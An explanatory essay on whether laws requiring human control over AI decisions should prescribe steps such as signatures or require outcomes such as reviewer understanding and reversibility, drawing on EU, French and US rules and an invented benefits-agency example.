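# Procedural and outcome-based requirements for human control over AI decisions

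## What a rule on human control can require

Rules on human control let an organisation use an AI system in decisions about people only if a person keeps control of those decisions. They appear in data protection law, in AI law and in the internal policies of agencies and firms. Some require a step, such as a signature, a review or a written reason. Others require a result, which may be that a person understands the decision, could explain it or could reverse it. Regulators and researchers disagree about which kind of rule protects people better, and some think that neither is enough alone.

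In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency uses an AI system to compare claimants' files with tax and employment records. Each week the system recommends stopping 1,000 payments, and 50 of those recommendations are wrong because the claimant is still entitled to the money. Four officers review the recommendations, each working 35 hours a week, so together they have 8,400 minutes, or 8.4 minutes per case. An officer sees a wrong recommendation about once in twenty cases, or roughly every 2 hours and 48 minutes, and nothing distinguishes it from the other nineteen.

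The agency here is the organisation, meaning the firm or public body that uses the AI system and must comply with the rule. Each officer is a reviewer, the person whom the rule assigns to check or make the decision. An officer who keeps a payment running against the system's recommendation makes an override. Suppose that a legislator wants people in control of these decisions and drafts three alternative rules, one sentence each:

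- Rule A: An officer must sign each decision to stop a payment.
- Rule B: The officer must be able to explain from the file why the payment should stop.
- Rule C: The officer must be able to reverse the decision before it does lasting harm.

Rule A is a procedural requirement, which the agency meets when a stated step occurs. Rules B and C are outcome-based requirements, which the agency meets when a stated condition of human control holds. Under Rule B, an understanding requirement, the responsible person must grasp, or be able to explain, why the decision is right. Under Rule C, a reversibility requirement, a person must be able to change or undo the decision before its harm becomes permanent.

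### What an inspector would look for

Under Rule A, the inspector needs the week's decision log and a list of the officers. The log should show a signature from a listed officer against every stopped payment. One missing signature is a breach. The check takes little effort, but it doesn't show whether anyone opened a file. An officer who signs 250 decisions in a row on Friday afternoon has complied. This is token involvement, in which a human step takes place but has no influence on the result.

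Under Rule B, the inspector draws a sample of files and asks the officer responsible for each one why the payment should stop. A good answer points to something in the file, such as a payslip that shows earnings above the limit. An answer like "The system gave it a high score" only repeats the recommendation. AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, lists questions that would suit these interviews, including whether reviewers have access to the data the algorithm used, whether they know which factors it takes into account, and whether they could make the decision without it.

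The inspector would also calculate whether reviewers have enough time to read the files. The Spanish data protection authority's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* gives the example of a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which means reading and analysing 21 pages a minute. Nobody could do that, however competent. The invented agency's workload is less extreme, but if a claimant's file runs to 40 pages, 8.4 minutes allows under 13 seconds a page.

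Rule B does not specify whether the officer must understand the system or only the case, though its wording ("from the file") covers the case. An officer who finds the payslip has corroborated the system's conclusion by checking it against evidence, even without knowing how the system reached it. The Dutch authority thinks a reviewer also needs at least a general understanding of how the algorithm arrives at its results, because a reviewer without one would have to redo the whole assessment to weigh the output.

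For Rule C, the inspector needs to work out three dates: when the payment stops, when the officer could first learn of a mistake, and when the harm becomes permanent. The third date is contentious. The agency may say that back payment repairs all the harm, but a claimant who lost a flat in the third week will disagree. AEPD points out that some effects happen too fast for anyone to intervene, as when a decision keeps a passenger off a flight. The inspector also needs access to the system to check that the officer can actually restore a payment. AP describes a manager who sees at once that a monitoring algorithm has attached an underperformance alert to the wrong employee, but who has never received instructions for changing anything in the system.

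### Control is a different thing from accuracy

The outcome that Rules B and C require is human control, not correct decisions, so an agency can satisfy both and still decide wrongly. Suppose an officer reads a file carefully, finds a tax record that shows a new job, explains clearly why payment was stopped, and has a month to reverse the decision. If the tax record belongs to another person with the same name, the claimant loses money that was due even though the agency has met both rules.

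Conversely, if the agency dismissed its four officers and let the system stop all 1,000 payments, 950 of the decisions (95%) would be right, but no human would have control over them.

Rule B does promote accuracy somewhat, since a sound explanation for a wrong decision ought to be hard to find. But the file may contain the error that misled the system, and then the explanation will seem sound anyway. Adding a person also doesn't always improve the decision. AP accepts that reviewers have their own biases, and that some distrust an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate than they are. A legislator who only wanted fewer wrong stops could set a maximum error rate without mentioning officers in the rule.

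### Having an ability and demonstrating it

Rules B and C require an ability ("must be able to"), which an officer may have even if nobody has ever tested it. An agency may also hold impressive evidence of an ability that its officers lack, such as 250 written explanations that all contain the same pasted paragraph.

Even the first half, having the ability, takes more than permission. A reviewer may be allowed to overrule a system and still face obstacles in practice, as AP notes. Its example is the Polish public employment service, which gave staff a handbook stating that the system recorded any change they made. Staff feared punishment for errors and rarely went against the algorithm's result. They had formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but it is much more doubtful whether they had real authority, meaning effective control over what is decided.

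*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) explains that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires organisations to comply and to show that they do. The paper also finds that the regulation holds organisations accountable for providing meaningful human intervention but sets no quality requirements for the human part of the decision. Organisations must therefore prove that their human intervention is meaningful without a clear legal standard for it.

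One source of evidence is how often reviewers reject the system's output. AP treats that count as a starting point for further investigation. It can't be much more, because a low count may mean that the reviewers are careless or that the system is rarely wrong. A more direct measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject. If the four officers reject 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations, their catch rate is 60%.

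In ordinary work, nobody knows which of the system's outputs are wrong, so the organisation can use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches them. The Dutch authority suggests this and calls it mystery shopping. Such tests would mainly expose automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output with too little checking. An officer who could explain any file if asked may still approve the two-hundredth of the week with barely a look. The authority also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm openly, so the test may change the behaviour it measures.

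### Means, performance and management

Regulators in other fields have faced the same choice for decades. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of an organisation's activity.

A rule at the acting stage requires the organisation to use certain technologies or follow certain steps. Coglianese and Lazer call this kind of rule technology-based, but "means-based" is clearer because it also covers behaviour that involves no technology. A performance-based rule applies at the output stage. It sets a result that the organisation must reach or avoid, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and leaves the method open. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires the organisation to analyse its own risks, write procedures to control them, and monitor and correct what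 goes wrong.

An example from food safety shows why a legislator might want a rule that requires firms to plan. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, known as "poke and sniff", which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry firms to identify the points in their process where they could control a hazard, set their own limit for each point, decide how and how often to check it, and keep records. The regulator could inspect the plan and the records, and also take its own samples.

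Rule A is means-based because it prescribes a step. Rules B and C are performance-based in form, because each sets a condition and lets the agency meet it through training, better files, more officers or a later stop date. They fit this category imperfectly, however. In Coglianese and Lazer's scheme, the output is a social good or harm, which for the agency would be claimants who wrongly lose their income. Rules B and C specify something one step earlier, the relation between the officer and the decision. They count as performance rules if human control is itself the good that the law is meant to secure, or if it is a workable proxy for fewer wrongful stops. Coglianese and Lazer allow proxies that correlate well with the real output.

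None of the three drafts is management-based. A management-based rule for the agency might read: "The agency must find out where its officers are likely to miss wrong recommendations, set limits, test against them, and correct what fails."

Which type works best depends, in Coglianese and Lazer's analysis, on two conditions. Prescribed means suit a sector whose members operate alike and whose technology is stable, since one good method will then fit nearly everyone. Performance rules suit problems where government can measure the output cheaply. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules. Human control of AI decisions looks like a candidate. The organisations range from benefits offices to banks and hospitals, their systems change quickly, and nobody can read an officer's understanding off a meter. (A reversal deadline is easier to check,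 so Rule C may belong in a different box from Rule B.)

The case for management rules is only theoretical, because they can also produce mere paperwork. A Massachusetts law requires firms to plan reductions in their use of toxic chemicals, but it does not require them to follow the plans.

### Where the dispute began in law

The legal argument grew out of the word "solely" in Article 22(1) of the GDPR, which gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit that someone is legally entitled to is such an effect. Levitina explains that although the article is written as an individual right, it operates as a general prohibition, so claimants do not have to invoke it. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, based on explicit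 consent or authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

If the ban covers only decisions made solely by automated means, then involving a human anywhere in the process takes the decision outside the ban. If Rule A were the test, the invented agency would be tempted to have someone sign each case, since a few seconds per signature would turn 1,000 automated decisions into 1,000 human ones. Levitina warns that an organisation that reads the article narrowly may also conclude that it need not tell people about the automated processing, and people who do not know about it can hardly complain.

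The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines adopted in final form on 6 February 2018. AEPD quotes the central passage, under which an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. To count as human involvement, oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation's data protection impact assessment should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

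The article's threshold looks procedural because it depends on whether a human was involved, but the guidelines fill it with conditions close to Rules B and C, so a signature alone is not enough. AEPD illustrates the point about authority with a prisoner's parole application that is supported by an algorithmic prediction of reoffending. The prison officer handling the case can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision, so the officer's role does not count as the required human involvement, however closely he or she reads the file.

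The guidelines leave much unsettled. "Actual influence on the result" is easy to see when an officer overrides the system but hard to see when the officer agrees. At the invented agency, a month with no overrides would mean that officers had accepted about 200 wrong recommendations. If the system made no mistakes, however, even a very diligent officer would have no overrides. Seven years after the guidelines, AP still wrote that nobody had fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

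The Court of Justice of the EU has since widened the article's reach. In the *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023, which AEPD summarises, the court held that automatically generating a value about a person is itself an automated decision when another organisation receives that value and relies on it decisively in making its own decision. The ruling concerned two separate organisations, but its reasoning still poses a difficulty for the agency, because the more heavily the officers rely on the recommendation, the more it looks like the decision.

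Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, and Article 22 of the GDPR may change. The European Commission has proposed to clarify that solely automated decisions are allowed when specific conditions are met, and that an organisation may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. This reasoning appears in recital 38 of the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft that marks up the Commission's proposal. The Council's draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The word "solely" stays in the law until the Council and the European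 Parliament agree on a text. Their talks will begin only once Parliament's members have agreed their own position, as reported in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

Anyone choosing between Rules A, B and C, or combining them, has to consider which is hardest to fake compliance with for an agency that doesn't want to pay for real review, and which lets an inspector measure compliance at a cost the regulator can afford. They also have to consider under which rule the four officers, with 8.4 minutes per case, have real authority over whether a payment stops.

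## The case for requiring a recorded human step

Rule A requires an officer to sign each decision to stop a payment. It is easy to mock because a signature takes a moment and doesn't show that anyone thought about the claimant. The rule's defenders would answer that a rule also has to work for the people who must obey and enforce it.

An inspector can check Rule A from the benefits agency's decision log alone. Two inspectors who read the same log should agree, and a simple program could check every case every night. Under Rule B, one inspector may accept an explanation that another would reject. Rule A also lets the agency know, before it hires anyone, what it must do. Organisations that rely on "meaningful" human intervention under the GDPR lack that certainty.

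Rule A also treats claimants alike, because every stopped payment needs the same step, whether or not an inspector samples the case. It puts an officer's name on each decision, so a claimant can ask for that officer and a manager can see how many stops each officer signed in a day.

### Fixing the content in advance

The general argument for precise rules comes from the economics of law. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided. The content of a rule is decided before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 50, while the content of a standard is decided afterwards, as when a court judges whether a driver's speed was reasonable.

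A rule usually costs more to write than a standard, because the lawmaker must work out beforehand what people ought to do. A standard costs more to use, because each person has to guess what a court would accept and each court has to work it out again. A rule is therefore worth the extra cost when the same situation comes up often. If F is the extra cost of writing the rule and s is the saving each time someone applies it, the rule recovers its extra cost after F/s applications. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law if they can find out in advance, at little cost, what it requires.

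A hypothetical example illustrates how this favours Rule A. Suppose an inspector needs 30 minutes to judge whether an officer's review of a file was "meaningful" but only one minute to check a signature, and lawmakers need an extra 1,000 hours to agree on a precise step. Checking signatures saves 29 minutes per file, so inspectors recover the lawmakers' extra time after about 2,070 files. At 50 files a week, that takes about 41 weeks for one agency, or about two weeks if the rule covers 20 such agencies.

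That sum includes only the cost of writing and applying the law, not what the law achieves. Kaplow's analysis also deals with rules that cover too much or too little. Rule A covers too much because it requires a signature even when the claimant has written in to say that the payment should stop, and too little because it allows an officer to sign without opening the file.

Kaplow's argument also concerns whether a requirement's content is fixed in advance, so it doesn't favour procedural requirements as such. "The agency must be able to restore a payment within 14 days" is fixed in advance but describes an outcome, while "An officer must meaningfully review each case" describes a step but leaves most of its content to be decided later. The argument applies fully to Rule A only because a signature needs so little interpretation.

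### Why lawmakers choose human oversight

Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, asked why EU policy kept returning to human oversight as the remedy for automated decisions by courts and public bodies, despite plenty of research showing that people supervise machines badly. Her answer is partly that legal institutions have always worked through judges and case workers, so a rule that keeps a person in the process requires no great change in how lawyers think about decisions. A 2020 European Commission white paper, which she discusses, gives an example close to the benefits agency, in which a human would always take the decision to reject an application for social security.

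The other part of Koulu's answer is that oversight is easy to implement and observe. Engineers can write it into a system's specification as easily as legislators can write it into a statute. Afterwards, digital traces and metadata show that a user pressed the button or ticked the box. Koulu criticizes this policy, so her account of its attractions is more credible than a supporter's would be.

### Clinicians and insurance denials

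American states have written rules of this kind for health insurers. Before paying for a treatment, an insurer may check whether it is medically necessary, and many now use software to help decide. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), a review of an article by the law professor Jennifer Oliva, reports a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars software tools from denying, delaying, or modifying health care services on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may determine medical necessity. They must do so by "reviewing and considering" the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the individual clinical circumstances.

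The California law therefore requires someone with the right licence and competence to look at that material and then make a decision. A doctor's signature on a denial that the software had in effect already made would not be enough. The bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *CA SB1120*, was much looser. It required a licensed physician to supervise the use of the tools, which one physician could arguably have done for a whole system without opening any patient's file.

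The California statute also produces a good deal of evidence. An insurer that refuses a treatment must explain its reasons in writing, describe the criteria it used and give the clinical grounds. The letter to the patient's doctor must name the professional responsible and give a direct telephone number or extension. The state regulator for health plans reviews compliance during its periodic onsite surveys and may impose a penalty for each failure.

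The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires the medical director to "individually review the denial" before an insurer denies a claim or a request for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) on grounds of medical necessity. During that review the director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The law took effect on 1 July 2026, as the Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) confirms.

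The medical director can satisfy this requirement by reviewing a denial drafted by another person or by software. The director must look at the denial individually, form a medical judgement and not rely solely on the recommendation. The word "individually" seems to rule out approving a batch with one click. "Solely" is a much weaker condition, and it causes the same problem here as in the GDPR. A director who reads the software's recommendation and glances at one laboratory result has arguably not relied solely on the software.

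Arizona already had something close to Rule A. A medical director with an Arizona licence had to put any denial of prior authorisation in writing, explain it and sign it, according to *HB 2175*, the Arizona House of Representatives' official summary of the bill. The new law adds the individual review and the independent judgement, which suggests that legislators no longer trusted the signature to guarantee either. An earlier version, which the House also summarised, would have prohibited the use of AI to deny claims on medical grounds. The enacted text does not mention AI, so "any other source" covers a nurse or an outside contractor as well as a program.

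The bill's sponsor, Julie Willoughby, defended it partly as a way to attach a person's name to each refusal. Fox News reported her statement that the decision must come from a licensed physician, "not an anonymous program".

Other states have chosen different acts:

- Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 would require a "qualified human professional" to review each determination before it becomes final. The bill doesn't require independent judgement or forbid reliance on the AI's output, as Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) points out, so it comes nearest to Rule A.
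- Pennsylvania's House Bill 1925 and Senate Bill 1113 would require a healthcare provider to review the patient's records, document the assessment and, for a refusal, exercise judgement independent of the AI's recommendation. These were still bills in the first quarter of 2026, like Oklahoma's.
- Iowa's House File 2635, in effect since July 2026, allows AI to do the initial review but not to be the sole basis for a denial. The reviewing organisation must explain a denial in writing and attest to the reviewer's qualifications, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).
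- Utah's Senate Bill 319 will apply from January 2027 and repeats Arizona's wording on independent judgement and sole reliance.

None of these laws applies as broadly as it appears to. ERISA, the federal statute on benefit plans run by private employers, overrides much state law and offers patients few remedies of its own, a combination that Monahan calls Kafka-esque.

### Ten seconds a case

The main objection to Rule A is that an agency can satisfy it without its officers checking the recommendations. Suppose the four officers at the benefits agency spend 10 seconds on each case, enough to click on it, sign and move to the next. Signing all 1,000 cases then takes about 2.8 hours a week, or 2% of the officers' combined 140 hours. The log is complete and the agency has satisfied Rule A, but all 50 wrong recommendations go through unless an officer happens to notice something in those 10 seconds.

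The agency could comply with Rule A without the other 137 hours. One officer could sign everything on Monday morning, and the agency could move the other three to different work. The rule therefore gives the agency no reason to pay for real review, and a manager trying to save money has a reason to cut it.

Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* also describes token review, at a large health insurer. Reviewers concentrate on the hardest cases, check the lower-risk recommendations for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system stores a name and a timestamp. The article comes from CureIS Healthcare, a company with an interest in the problem, and gives no data on how common the practice is. But its description is plausible, and there are better-documented cases of token review.

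Koulu warns that human oversight may become "an empty procedural shell". Oversight is attractive because anyone can verify afterwards that the human step took place, but for the same reason people can come to accept the step in place of the protection it was meant to give. An organisation may then justify automating more decisions by pointing to the person who signs them. On this view, Rule A could leave claimants worse off than if the organisation admitted that the system decides, because the legal limits on automated decisions would then at least apply.

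Recording a name on the decision can also put the blame on the wrong person. Koulu cites M. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's action despite having had little control over it. An officer with 10 seconds per case is in that position. If a claimant loses a flat because of a wrong stop, the officer's name will be in the log, though the manager who set the workload had far more influence on the outcome.

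### Stronger procedures

Defenders of procedure can reply that these objections apply only to bad procedures, and that if a signature doesn't make officers read the file, the legislator should require steps that do.

A signature has no connection with the contents of the file. The most familiar way to address this is to require a written reason as well. Koulu explains that courts use reasons to show the parties that someone considered what they said, and that general clauses can't do this. The agency's rule would have to require something particular, such as the document that shows the claimant's new income and the amount. If writing that down takes two minutes, 1,000 reasons take about 33 hours, which the officers have time for. They could still copy the detail from the system's summary without checking it.

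A legislator could also require officers to record a judgement before they see the system's recommendation. This is meant to stop them from starting with the system's answer and looking for reasons to agree. The officer would open the file, enter "stop" or "continue", and then see the recommendation, while a log recorded the time of each step. Pennsylvania's bills are similar in that they call for a documented assessment and independent judgement, but Mondaq's account of them mentions no rule that the judgement must come before the recommendation. Experiments would be needed to show whether the order changes what reviewers decide.

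This procedure is hard to apply at the benefits agency because officers receive only the files in which the system has recommended a stop. They therefore know the recommendation as soon as a file arrives. To hide it, the agency would have to mix in files that the system had passed. If it added one such file for each recommended stop, the officers would have 2,000 files a week and 4.2 minutes for each.

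A minimum review time prevents officers from signing a decision after ten seconds. If the system won't accept a decision until the file has been open for five minutes, 1,000 cases take at least 83 hours. Four officers have 8.4 minutes per case, so they couldn't meet a longer minimum. A ten-minute minimum would take 167 hours and require a fifth officer. The main advantage is that the agency no longer saves money when its officers skim, though they could still spend the required time on other work. Koulu also reports the philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's argument that apparent inefficiencies in court procedure may be useful, because silences and pauses leave room for discretion.

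Finally, a second reviewer protects against one officer's fatigue or carelessness. The EU's AI Act has a two-person check for certain biometric identification systems. Suppose each officer working alone catches 60% of wrong recommendations, and a payment continues if either officer objects. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a given error 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the pair catches 84%, or 42 of the 50 instead of 30. But two officers who read the same misleading summary tend to miss the same errors, and if the second officer just trusts the first, the catch rate stays at 60%. Each officer also has only half as long per case, which may lower the 60%.

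### How far a better procedure answers the objection

The reply does answer the objection that a ten-second signature could satisfy a procedural requirement. It also keeps much of the benefit Kaplow's argument identifies, because Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is set. A rule that requires a minimum time, a cited document and a second officer is more complicated than Rule A, but the agency can still read it in advance and the inspector can still check compliance from records.

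Better records also help inspectors find reviews in which the officer barely looked at the file, a benefit that critics of procedure tend to undervalue. If the rule requires the agency to record when each file is opened and signed, an inspector can identify the most cursory reviews without interviewing anyone. For example, an officer who signed a 40-page file 10 seconds after opening it can't have read it all. A longer interval doesn't prove that the officer thought about the file.

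Compliance costs much more with these steps, though. If the agency mixes in the extra files, has two officers look at each one and keeps to a five-minute minimum, it needs 4,000 reviews a week, which take 333 hours and require ten officers instead of four. Enforcement may still be cheap, but an agency that pays for ten officers has more to gain from finding a way around each step.

The wording of the American laws shows a further difficulty. When legislators wanted more than a signature, they used phrases such as "reviewing and considering" and "independent medical judgment", which describe mental activity that logs do not record. To find out whether an Arizona medical director exercised independent judgement, an inspector would have to ask what the director looked at and why the director agreed with the denial. This is almost the same interview that Rule B requires. In Kaplow's terms, the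 legislators added a standard to their rule, and someone must now work out afterwards what that standard means.

The legislator could avoid such phrases and prescribe only observable steps, but would then need to know which steps work. Five minutes may be plenty for a file with one payslip and far too little for one of 40 pages. Finding out requires testing different procedures with real officers on files containing planted errors and comparing the catch rates, so choosing a good procedure depends on measuring an outcome at least once.

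In some fields, one trial would be enough. A regulator could run it, write the best procedure into the rule and spare every later agency the expense, which is the saving Kaplow has in mind. How long the rule stayed effective would depend on the conditions Coglianese and Lazer set for prescribed means, which are that organisations work alike and technology is stable. Benefits offices may be similar enough. Their software is less likely to stay the same, and a new version that makes different mistakes could make last year's procedure useless even though every officer still followed it.

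## The case for requiring that a person understands the decision

An officer who understands why a payment should stop relies less on a procedure that a software update could make useless. If a new version of the system misreads a certain kind of record, that officer will look in the file for a reason to stop the payment and may find none. Rule B tries to secure this kind of review by requiring that the officer be able to explain from the file why the payment should stop.

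Supporters of Rule B can also argue that a person who cannot say why a decision is right has not made it, and has only passed on the system's decision. Suppose an officer signs because the system recommended stopping a claimant's payments, and would have signed the opposite recommendation just as readily. That officer has a reason for signing but none for taking away this claimant's money.

A claimant can use a payslip to dispute "you earned €1,200 in March", but has no way to dispute "the system flagged your file". The power to override is also of little use to an officer who has no grounds for using it. If the four officers overrode 50 of the week's 1,000 recommendations at random, they would on average correct two or three of the system's 50 errors and keep paying about 47 people who weren't entitled.

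Taken strictly, though, the argument rules out too much. An officer who reads a doctor's letter about a claimant's back injury usually can't say why the diagnosis is right, yet nobody thinks the doctor decided the claim. The officer knows what kind of question doctors can answer, sees that the doctor has answered it, and applies the law on incapacity. The defensible claim is therefore the weaker one that the officer must be able to say why the decision is right, given what he or she has good reason to accept from others. This leaves open what an officer must know about an AI system before treating its output like the doctor's letter.

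### Four things a rule might demand

"Understanding" is vague enough that two legislators could vote for the same sentence and expect different things from it. Suppose one of the week's wrong recommendations concerns Marta, an invented claimant who works part-time and may earn up to €600 a month without losing her benefit. Tax records show that her employer paid her €1,200 in March, so the system recommends stopping her benefit. The employer had fallen behind and was paying her for three months at once, at €400 a month. The law in this example counts wages in the month a person earns them, so Marta never exceeded the limit. Her payslip is in the file and lists the three months.

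An officer might understand her case in any of four ways:

- **Knowing the system's general limits.** The officer knows that the system counts wages by the date of payment and is therefore unreliable when employers pay late. The officer doesn't yet know whether Marta's employer did.
- **Knowing the main factors in this case.** The officer knows that the March wage figure produced the recommendation, and that Marta's age, rent and earlier claims had no effect on it.
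- **Predicting how the output would change if a fact changed.** The officer can say that the system would have left Marta's payment alone if the same €1,200 had arrived as €400 in each of three months.
- **Justifying the decision independently of the system.** The officer reads the payslip, applies the €600 limit to each month and concludes that the payment should continue. If someone deleted the recommendation from the file, the officer could still reach that conclusion and defend it.

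An officer can reach the last of these without the others. A new officer who knows benefits law but has never seen the system could decide Marta's case correctly from the payslip. Conversely, an officer can know exactly how the system reached its output and still be wrong about the case. If the tax record belongs to another person with the same name, the officer may correctly name the wage figure as the main factor and predict that a lower figure would have changed the result, but neither of these facts about the system shows whether the claimant earned the money.

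Knowledge of the system helps an officer decide what to check. An officer who has 8.4 minutes for a 40-page file can go straight to the payslip if they know about the problem with late wages. The agency can also teach the system's general limits in one course, while independent justification takes time in every case. If it takes 15 minutes per file, 1,000 files take 250 hours, and the agency needs eight officers instead of four.

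Rule B's phrase "from the file" suggests that the rule requires independent justification. An agency with only four officers will prefer to read it as requiring the main factors, because the system can show those on screen. However, the explanation it shows may be made up.

### California's three-part test

The California Privacy Protection Agency has written a test that any business can apply to its own reviewers. Its board adopted the regulations on 24 July 2025, and a business that already uses the technology must comply by 1 January 2027, as Wilson (2025), in *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, explains. They apply when a business uses technology to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making in a significant decision about a person, such as one on a loan, a job or housing. They don't apply if a human is involved. To count as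 involved, the reviewer must:

- understand how to "interpret and use the technology's output" when deciding;
- "review and analyze" that output, along with anything else that is "relevant to make or change the decision"; and
- hold "the authority to make or change the decision" in the light of that analysis.

A business may legally fail this test, but it must then carry out a risk assessment, tell people beforehand that it uses the technology, give them access to information about that use and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A business can avoid these duties by paying for a competent reviewer, and Littler, an employment law firm, suggests that employers consider adding adequate human review for this reason.

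The test covers some of the four kinds of understanding more fully than others. Knowing how to interpret the output must include some knowledge of the system's general limits. The reviewer must also analyse other relevant information, which is a step towards an independent justification, but doesn't have to reach a conclusion that would stand without the output. If a business made the decision about Marta, her payslip would be relevant, and a reviewer who never opened it would fail the test however well they knew the system.

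The regulations don't expressly require the reviewer to know the main factors or to predict how the output would change. The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected a proposal that reviewers should also analyse "a thorough description of the technologies' decisionmaking logic". In *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains its replies to public comments, the agency said that the definition was already a "clear performance-based standard" and that analysing the output includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. The agency also refused other commenters' request to replace "relevant" information with "necessary" information, though it said that a reviewer need not go through all the information.

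The requirement is only partly "performance-based" in Coglianese and Lazer's terms. It specifies what the reviewer must know, which is how to interpret an output, but it also prescribes an act, which is to "review and analyze". An inspector could confirm that a reviewer had opened the output and the payslip and still not know what the reviewer understood.

### The French decision on algorithms

In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council placed the duty to understand on the organisation. The case concerned a law that let public bodies make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. The law's challengers objected that some algorithms can revise their own rules as they learn, so an administration would not know which rules had produced a decision.

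The Council upheld the law on conditions. The body responsible for the algorithm must master it and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person concerned, "en détail et sous une forme intelligible" (in detail and in an intelligible form), how the algorithm handled their case. The Council therefore concluded that no public body may base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation.

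Other conditions support this one. The decision must include a statement that it is based on an algorithm, and the person can ask the administration for the main features of how it used the algorithm. The administration can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that processes sensitive data, such as health data, or one whose workings it can't disclose without revealing a protected secret. If the person appeals, the administration must decide again without relying only on the algorithm.

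An explanation of this kind gives the main factors in a decision without justifying it. The agency could give Marta a clear, detailed and accurate explanation that its algorithm compared the wages paid in March with the monthly limit, and the decision would still be wrong. But Marta would see the mistake at once and could send in her payslip. The Council's condition therefore protects people who can read an explanation and have the evidence to answer it, even if no officer understands their case.

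The Council's ban on self-revising algorithms is narrow. Many AI systems learn during development and then stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. A public body that validates each version can say that the system never revises its own rules without control, even if nobody can follow how it reaches a given result. The duty to explain in detail would be harder for that body to meet. Both conditions apply only where the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision, so a public body could avoid them by basing the decision partly on something else, as the word "solely" in the GDPR also allows.

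### Clinical software in the United States

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To be exempt, software must meet four criteria, the fourth of which concerns understanding. The maker must intend the software to enable a health care professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional is not meant to "rely primarily on any of such recommendations" in diagnosing or treating a patient.

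Software that fails the criterion is still lawful, but it counts as a device, so its maker normally has to meet the FDA's device requirements. The statute's test is whether the software lets doctors understand its recommendations if they want to, not whether a particular doctor understood a particular recommendation.

The FDA's current guidance dates from January 2026 and isn't binding. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of it, sets out what the FDA recommends that makers give clinicians:

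- the software's purpose and its intended users and patients;
- the medical information that it needs as input;
- a plain-language account of how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, with the data and the study results; and
- relevant information about the individual patient, including any input that was missing or corrupted.

In one of the guidance's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The maker tells clinicians that it trained the software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but the software still fails the criterion. Clinicians can't tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Software that ranks cancer drugs does pass, because it provides the full reports of the clinical studies, summarises the strength of each, and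 identifies those that best match the patient, so a doctor can read the studies and disagree with the ranking.

The FDA expects clinicians to be told the system's limits and the main factors in the case so that they can reach their own judgement. It doesn't expressly ask that they be able to predict the software's output, although a clinician who sees how the software matched a patient to a guideline could often work out how a different test result would have changed the recommendation.

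The guidance also treats time as part of understanding. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation by Faruq and Deoras (2026), describes software that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. A version that predicts an event within the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under such pressure. The same reasoning would count against the benefits agency, where there is no medical emergency but the workload allows only 8.4 minutes per file.

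### Evidence about the case instead of insight into the system

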